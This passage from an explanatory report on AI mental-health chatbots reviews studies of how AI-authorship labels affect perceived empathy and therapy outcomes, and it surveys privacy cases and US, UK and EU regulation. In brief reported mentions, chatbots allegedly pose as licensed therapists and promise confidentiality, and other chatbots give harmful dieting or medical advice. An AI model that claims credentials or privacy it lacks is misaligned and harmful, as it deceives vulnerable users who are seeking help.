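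The effect also appears when people describe their own troubles. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that people felt more supported by AI-written replies when those replies were labelled as written by a human. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected, without being prompted, that the supposed human had used AI also gave lower ratings.

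The effect persists in longer conversations. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling* (Keung and So, 2025), 110 people in Hong Kong chatted for 50 minutes with the same GPT-4 chatbot about something that worried them. The half who believed they were writing to a human counsellor rated the support 7.12 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.34 among those who knew it was AI (d of about 0.5). When the researchers told the first group that the counsellor was an AI, its average rating fell to 6.61.

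Stress fell by 0.67 points on a ten-point scale among people who believed the counsellor was human and by 0.54 among those who knew it was an AI. It did not rise again when people learned the truth. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the relief may have come from writing about a worry for 50 minutes. But being told the counsellor was human or AI changed people's opinion of the chat much more than it changed how they felt about their problem.

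### How much the label matters next to the text

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) had 1,454 people each read one reply to a medical question from Reddit and rate its empathy from 1 to 5. They varied both who wrote the reply and who readers were told had written it.

| Average empathy rating | Label: physician | Label: chatbot |
|---|---|---|
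| Chatbot wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot label lowered ratings by about 0.3 points, while the chatbot's text raised them by about 1 point. When both were honestly labelled, the chatbot therefore still scored higher than the physician, 3.30 to 2.58. The comparison favours the chatbot, because the physicians were answering strangers on a forum, and independent raters found their replies far more rushed than the chatbot's. The team also removed people who could not say who had supposedly written the reply. About twice as many people remained in the "physician" groups as in the "chatbot" groups, which suggests that many missed the chatbot label or didn't believe it.

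Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, tested relationship advice on 641 people and then on another 500, and found only limited evidence of a bias against AI. In the first experiment, though, average ratings on all four measures were lower when advice was labelled as AI-written than when it was labelled as human-written. The AI's advice scored 3.91 out of 5 for overall quality with the AI label and 4.13 with the human one. The label's effect did not meet the team's strict threshold for significance, so the results are about as consistent with a small penalty as with none. The team had also chosen the most human-sounding texts, which may have made the AI label less believable.

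When people are told truthfully whether AI or a human wrote a message, results range from a tie to a clear lead for AI. The University of Southern California reports that AI messages made people feel more heard than messages from untrained humans, but less so once people learned that AI had written them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* says that people in the same study felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the labels were accurate.

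People may still want a human to respond to them. In the first three studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI would respond to an imagined event, usually an unhappy one. The replies were always labelled truthfully. Participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI's replies higher. The AI's lead was nearly one point on a seven-point scale when students wrote the human replies, but only about 0.2 points when crisis responders and other people chosen for their skill wrote them.

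### Whether the label affects treatment

Whether people get better matters more than how they rate a message. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) tested that outcome most directly in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*. For nine weeks, 263 Swedish adults had access to an online CBT course or were on a waitlist. Four of the six groups got weekly written feedback on their exercises. A therapist wrote the feedback for two of these groups, and an OpenAI model wrote it for the other two, with a psychologist's approval. In each pair, the team lied to one group about who wrote the feedback and told the other the truth.

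Before the course, 74% of people considered human feedback more credible than AI feedback. Afterwards, people told that an AI had written their feedback scored 0.73 points lower (better) on a 68-point anxiety scale than those told a human had, with a 95% interval from 5.5 points better to 4.1 points worse. The label had no detectable effect on anxiety or working alliance.

This is encouraging, but the trial could have missed a meaningful effect. It stopped at 263 people instead of the planned 480, and only 96 of the 176 who were due to get feedback completed the final anxiety questionnaire. Many also doubted what the team had told them. On a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human), those told "human" averaged only 46.5. People who took the course without any feedback improved about as much as those who got it, so the feedback may have helped too little for its label to matter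 much.

The Swedish team lied to half of the people who got feedback, while Koko says it never lied to users. But the Swedish participants had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them, and an ethics authority approved the plan. Everyone could learn the truth at the end, though only about 20% asked.

### The case for telling people anyway

The case against a prominent label is that it makes support feel colder. A lonely person who feels less understood might stop writing, and a service that helps people could lose them over a technicality. In Sweden, few patients chose to find out who wrote their feedback, which could suggest that some don't much care.

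But the known drawback of telling users that AI wrote a message is a modest drop in ratings, and neither Keung and So nor the Swedish trial found that it reduced the benefit. Hiding the source takes away a choice that people make when they are offered it, as Wenger and colleagues found. It may also harm the human helpers. If users learn that some "human" messages come from a model, they may doubt all of them, and Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that this doubt alone makes a message less comforting.

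Users can also be hurt when they discover that a supportive message was written by AI. In *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts*, a study of supportive messages for young people, one participant compared undisclosed AI to finding a cardboard cutout where a person should be, and asked "how much more alone can you feel". This is one person's view, but services should probably avoid this risk above all with suicidal users.

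An app can avoid some of the problem by changing what the model writes. Suppose Sam tells a peer-support service about the worrying message from work, and the reply begins, "I've been there too." If a model wrote that, it is false, and an AI label makes that obvious. A reply that helps Sam list the evidence makes no such claim. The label mainly affected replies that expressed shared feeling, so a service that leaves those replies to people may lose less by labelling the ones AI writes.

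However, telling Sam that an AI wrote some bad advice may not stop Sam from taking it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that AI-written political messages moved people's views by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and an AI label did not significantly reduce this. Reis and colleagues did find that people were less willing to follow medical advice labeled as AI-generated, but they asked about imagined situations.

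### Therapists that aren't, and proof that isn't

Some chatbots claim to be licensed therapists. On platforms where users can create their own characters, anyone can make one called "therapist", and the model may then say it has a licence. In August 2025, the attorney general of Texas opened an investigation into Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly posed as licensed professionals and promised confidentiality, although the companies' terms allowed them to log conversations. An investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing, but falsely claiming a licence is more serious than omitting an AI label, because it implies that a regulator has checked the therapist's training and will hear users' complaints.

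Marketing can mislead without being false. "Clinically proven" might refer to a randomised trial with an active control, or to a before-and-after study of a version the company has since replaced. Users can learn little from the phrase unless the company names the study and says what the comparison group received.

References to regulators need the same care. A teenager who reads in an app store about Wysa's "breakthrough device" designation could easily mistake it for official approval.

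### The American Psychological Association's advice

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (November 2025) covers both general-purpose chatbots and wellness apps. It mainly advises against relying on either for psychotherapy, though they may be suitable alongside professional care. It says that some purpose-built apps may help, but that large, high-quality trials are lacking.

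In its advisory, the association asks users to tell their therapist which apps they use, so that the therapist can spot advice that conflicts with the treatment. Users may be relying too much on a chatbot if they prefer it to people, hide their use of it or spend excessive time with it. The association says developers should state clearly and repeatedly that the user is talking to an AI, and it wants a law against chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

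This advice is sensible for someone who has a therapist but less useful to someone who can't get one, although the advisory acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only private outlet for some young people. Psychologists also have a professional interest in the question, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

The association suggests limiting a chatbot's memory so that users don't imagine a continuous relationship. But a chatbot with no record of last week's conversation can't relate it to today's, and the consumer apps that Common Sense Media tested often missed danger because they didn't connect separate hints. Frequent reminders that the user is talking to software might reduce attachment without making danger harder to detect.

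### What happens to the data

People may tell a chatbot things they would not tell a person, because it feels more private. The American Psychological Association warns that chatbots often aren't private, because companies record these disclosures and may use them to build commercial profiles, under policies that are hard to understand.

HIPAA, the main US federal health-privacy law, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors who handle data for them, but generally not apps that people download for themselves. If Sam tells a therapist about a panic attack, HIPAA usually protects the therapist's notes, but if he types the same words into a wellbeing app, the main protection may be the app's own privacy policy. The company may also send his words to the supplier of its language model.

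The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against companies that break their promises. In 2023, it accused BetterHelp, which connects people with human therapists online, of promising to keep users' email addresses and health information private, then giving them to Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. The FTC also objected to a seal on BetterHelp's website that implied HIPAA compliance. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. In 2024, the telehealth company Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million in a case that included similar charges and involved the data of nearly 3.2 million people. Neither case was about AI, but a therapy chatbot can use the same advertising trackers, and it holds a word-for-word record of everything the user wrote.

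Security failures can expose data a company never meant to share. In 2018, hackers took usernames, email addresses and scrambled passwords from about 150 million accounts at MyFitnessPal, the food-tracking app. Stolen therapy records can do much more damage. After a hacker stole the files of the Finnish psychotherapy company Vastaamo, patients received individual messages in 2020 threatening to publish their therapists' notes unless they paid.

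Privacy can also conflict with safety. Therabot's researchers read participants' messages, and Sonar's coaches and clinicians see what students write, which lets them step in when someone is in danger. An app that nobody monitors is more private, but nobody will step in. Users need to know before they start typing whether anyone reads their messages. If they're mistaken, they may say more than they would to a human reader or wait for a call that never comes.

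Until companies make this clearer, the association advises people to leave out identifying details, check the privacy settings and ask for their data to be deleted. Developers can also collect less data. In the Swedish trial, the team sent the model only the text of each exercise, without the patient's age or gender, and the model stored none of it. A consumer app could do much the same, but it would still have to handle the names and workplaces people mention when describing their problems.

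## Illinois, the FDA and the legal line between wellness and treatment

How a company describes an app affects both its legal status and what users expect from it. Under US federal law, an app that promises to help people manage stress usually needs no review, while one that promises to treat an anxiety disorder is a medical device. Illinois bans AI therapy regardless of how strong the evidence for it is.

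### What Illinois forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. It bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as any service provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health.

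The word "improve" makes the ban broad enough that, on its own, it could cover Flourish, which aims to raise students' wellbeing. But the law exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and do not purport to offer therapy. A CBT workbook is clearly exempt. A chatbot that takes users through the same workbook might be too, if its maker doesn't call it therapy. But a court could decide that a program that replies to someone's distress is a service rather than self-help material.

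The law also exempts religious counselling and peer support. Peer supporters must be people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction, so some of Koko's volunteers would probably qualify, but a chatbot would not.

Users don't break any rules by talking to a chatbot. Someone in Chicago can still ask ChatGPT about panic attacks, and OpenAI probably isn't breaking the law by answering, because it doesn't sell ChatGPT as therapy.

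The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose fines of up to $10,000 for each one. The law does not define what counts as one violation, so the maximum fine for an app with 1,000 users in Illinois could be $10,000 if the department counts the service once, or $10 million if it counts every user. There seem to be no publicly reported fines so far, but Slingshot has already blocked Ash in the state because of the law.

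### What therapists may still do with AI

Licensed professionals in Illinois may use AI for scheduling, billing, record-keeping and finding referrals, as long as they take full responsibility for the results. Before using AI on a recording or transcript of a session, they must tell the client in writing what the AI will be used for and get the client's consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

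Professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. An Illinois therapist therefore probably couldn't give a client Limbic Care to use between sessions, as some NHS therapists do. The ban on detecting mental states may also make clients less safe, because it covers software that reads a client's messages overnight and alerts the therapist to suicidal thoughts. The law has no exception for emergencies.

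The Illinois law is less clear on whether a therapist may use AI to draft replies, as in the Swedish trial of written feedback. One clause allows AI to generate treatment recommendations if a professional reviews and approves them. Another limits AI to tasks that involve no therapeutic communication, and a reply about a client's anxiety is plainly therapeutic communication. The law also leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, so its effect on psychiatrists is uncertain.

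### Bans and disclosure laws in other states

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists six states besides Illinois: Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The bans can take different forms, and Nevada's is aimed more directly at AI companies than Illinois's. It bars companies from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care, and from offering a system specifically programmed to do work that would count as such care if a person did it.

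Utah and California allow these chatbots but set conditions.

| Law | What it covers | Main requirements | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 1806 | Therapy services and professionals' use of AI | A licensed professional must conduct therapy | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada AB 406 | AI sold as, or programmed to provide, professional mental health care | Companies may not offer it | Up to $15,000 per violation |
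| Utah HB 452 | Chatbots that a reasonable person would expect to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition | Tell users they are talking to AI, and do not sell their health data | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship | Disclose AI where users could be misled, have a protocol for suicidal thoughts, and remind minors to take breaks | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

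The Utah and California laws let people choose an app whose benefits nobody has proved. California's crisis protocol addresses a specific danger, but a company with a good protocol could still fail to recognise when a user needs it, as Wysa did.

State legislatures considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026).

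### One CBT app, three descriptions

Under federal law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025). The FDA can infer that intention from the company's statements, the product's design or how the company distributes it.

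Suppose a company makes an app that guides users through thought records like Sam's. It could describe the app in three ways, which correspond to examples an FDA official gave in the presentation *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025).

| The company's description | Likely legal status | FDA review before sale |
|---|---|---|
| "Build a positive outlook and manage everyday stress" | Not a device | No |
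| "Helps people diagnosed with anxiety practise a coping skill each day" | A device, but the FDA does not currently enforce device requirements for it | No |
| "Provides CBT for an anxiety disorder alongside a clinician's care" | A regulated device | Yes |

A wellness app becomes a medical device when the company offers it to people with a diagnosed condition, and it needs FDA review when the company offers it as treatment. The exercise in the app could be the same in all three cases.

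The FDA may consider an app a medical device despite a careful label if its design suggests a medical purpose. It would have good grounds to do so if the "everyday stress" app scored users on the GAD-7, told them they had an anxiety disorder and chose a course of treatment.

An app that needs FDA review can reach the market in three main ways. The company can show that the app is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, ask the FDA to classify it as a new type of low- or moderate-risk device, or seek full approval if it is high-risk.

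### The January 2026 wellness guidance

The FDA updated its policy on wellness products on 6 January 2026. To qualify under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product must be intended only for general wellness and be low risk. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) notes that the formal definition of a wellness product stayed the same, though more kinds of product may now qualify. Some of the new flexibility applies to wearable sensors that estimate measures such as blood pressure without piercing the skin. *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, from the law firm Honigman, also concludes that the update was not a wholesale revision.

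None of the guidance's nine worked examples is a chatbot. According to its sample claims, a company may say that tracking sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety", but the policy does not cover a product if the company claims it helps treat an anxiety disorder.

The FDA does not review most calorie counters either. It says that software that records food for weight management is not a device and poses no safety risk that calls for specific controls. That is reasonable for most users but overlooks people with eating disorders. An app that used a meal photo to recommend an insulin dose would not qualify as a wellness product, because that category excludes products intended to guide treatment decisions such as medication dosing.

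The low-risk test is hard to apply to chatbots. It asks whether a product is invasive, implanted or based on technology, such as lasers or radiation, that could endanger people without specific controls. A chatbot might endanger someone by missing a hint of suicidal thoughts, a kind of risk the guidance doesn't address. Slingshot's Derrick Hull told an FDA advisory committee in November 2025 that wellness products like Ash can remain low risk under the existing rules. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research non-profit, told the same meeting that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

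The FDA states in the guidance that qualifying as a wellness product does not show that a product is safe or effective.

### The FDA's hypothetical chatbot for depression

At that meeting, on 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its committee of outside experts to assess a hypothetical language-model therapist. A doctor would prescribe it to an adult with major depressive disorder who has repeatedly refused therapy, and the patient would use it alone at home.

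The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that members thought such a product could widen access and shorten waits. They also worried about missed signs of harm, made-up advice, privacy, overuse and changes in the model over time. Before approval, they wanted to see:

- a comparison group that gets more than a place on a waitlist
- as few exclusions as possible, so that participants resemble real patients
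- outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, such as how well people function in daily life
- the rate at which the product misses safety events
- testing that begins under a clinician's supervision

No trial of the apps described so far meets all these conditions. The Therabot trial was closely supervised but used a waitlist as its comparison group. Limbic's trial had a strong comparison group but excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves.

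Another difficulty is keeping participants from knowing which treatment they are getting. The FDA typically relies on double-blind randomised trials for digital mental health treatments that don't use AI, and an official asked for advice on how to blind a chatbot study, Law360 reported. The FDA describes a good sham treatment as one that matches the product except for the therapy. A chatbot that discusses hobbies, like the one in the UK AI Security Institute's trial, would come close, though that trial suggests it would be hard for a therapy chatbot to outperform.

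The committee was much more cautious about selling the product without a prescription. Members would consider this for people already diagnosed with depression only if it was mild and the evidence was as strong as that needed for supervised use. They thought it riskier still to let the chatbot diagnose depression. Someone who feels low and exhausted might have a thyroid disorder or bipolar disorder. Members said current AI could not reliably rule out other conditions or detect suicidal thoughts. They saw the greatest risk in a chatbot that diagnosed and treated several conditions related to sadness.

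Members also wanted large, separate trials and continuous clinical oversight before anyone prescribed such a product to children or adolescents, whom the FDA defined as people aged 21 and under. They were strongly uncomfortable with any non-prescription use at that age. They feared that poorer patients of any age would get chatbots while others got therapists.

The committee only advises the FDA, and its chair excluded general-purpose AI tools from the discussion at the start. The committee's warnings concerned products that make medical claims. A company can already put a similar chatbot in an app store, with no prescription and no trial, if it markets it for wellbeing.

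### Where authorisation stands

As of November 2026, the FDA had not authorised any therapy chatbot. GAO reports that two companies advertise an FDA designation that allows faster review for narrow medical uses. By late 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 other AI-enabled devices, and fewer than twenty digital mental health devices that didn't use AI.

A company that can sell its app as a wellness product has little reason to spend years seeking the FDA's permission to call it a treatment, unless it wants doctors to prescribe it or insurers to pay for it. The absence of an authorised chatbot therefore doesn't mean that the FDA has tested the leading products and rejected them.

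In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that outlines a possible new approach but sets no rules. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the FDA would judge risk under this approach by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong answer. By this standard, software that only writes text could still be high risk if it decides whether a suicidal user needs help.

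The FDA is also considering testing AI somewhat as medical boards test doctors, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). It might compare a chatbot with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a typical clinician. Such a test could catch dangerous replies, but products that don't help might still pass. Limbic's two studies suggest that skill in a session does not guarantee recovery.

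RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging products on both kinds of risk but warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and AI companies, which would benefit from lighter rules.

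### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In Britain and the EU, whether an app is regulated as a medical device also depends mainly on its intended purpose, and neither has a general ban on AI therapy like Illinois's. EU device rules exclude software meant only for lifestyle and wellbeing. Software that informs decisions about treatment usually falls into Class IIa or higher, which means an outside body must assess it before sale. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious.

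Britain still uses older device rules, which let makers certify some low-risk software themselves. Slingshot found no clear route through these rules for Ash, but companies that accept medical device status have one. Limbic, for example, obtained Class IIa certification in 2023 for a chatbot that helps assess people seeking NHS therapy.

### Whether bans protect people

Supporters of bans can point to Tessa's dieting advice and to the lack of any authorised product. A severely depressed person who believes an app is treating them may also put off seeing someone who could help. A ban prevents this without waiting for proof of harm, which is slow to collect and may never be conclusive.

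The Illinois ban depends on who conducts the therapy, so it has no exception for a chatbot that succeeds in large trials or even one that the FDA authorises. The law is meant to protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers as well as patients, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). A rule that required good evidence would protect patients just as well and give companies a reason to run better trials.

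Critics say bans push people towards general-purpose chatbots, and that probably happens to some extent, as it did after Ash left Britain. Whether those people are worse off depends on which app they leave and which chatbot they switch to. There is little evidence that purpose-built apps relieve depression better than ChatGPT, but some have stronger crisis procedures, which users could lose under a ban. Lawsuits may eventually bring general-purpose chatbots under similar rules. One alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026).

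### Regulating what an app does

The present rules depend too much on how products are labelled. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the FDA's committee that companies market products one way while people use them another. Judging a product by its intended use is still practical, because regulators can read an advertisement but cannot watch every conversation, and honest labels help people choose. But it would make sense to base some duties on what the software does as well. For example, any chatbot that holds long emotional conversations with the public could be required to pass tests of how it responds to a crisis, whether its maker calls it a therapist, a coach or an assistant.

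Makers of these apps also argue that premarket review is too slow for products that change every few months. The FDA's predetermined change control plans already address part of this problem. In a plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This would suit a change to an exercise or a crisis message. A plan for a new language model is harder to write because the company cannot fully predict the model's behaviour, and Guerrieri asks how specific these plans can be for generative AI.

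Therabot's Nicholas Jacobson told the committee that developers should test their own models continually while the FDA audits the process. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that the agency too often approves products first and looks for problems later. He also warned that companies could use FDA authorisation to defend themselves against compensation claims from injured users. MIT researchers proposed requiring companies to give outsiders access to their models for crisis simulations.

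An app's safety can change much faster than its average benefit, so regulators could require evidence of each on a different schedule. A company could prove once, in a trial against an active control, that its app helps. It could then repeat safety tests before every change of model, using simulated conversations, which are quick to run, and keep the old version running until the new one passed. Limbic could already do this because it uses fixed model versions.
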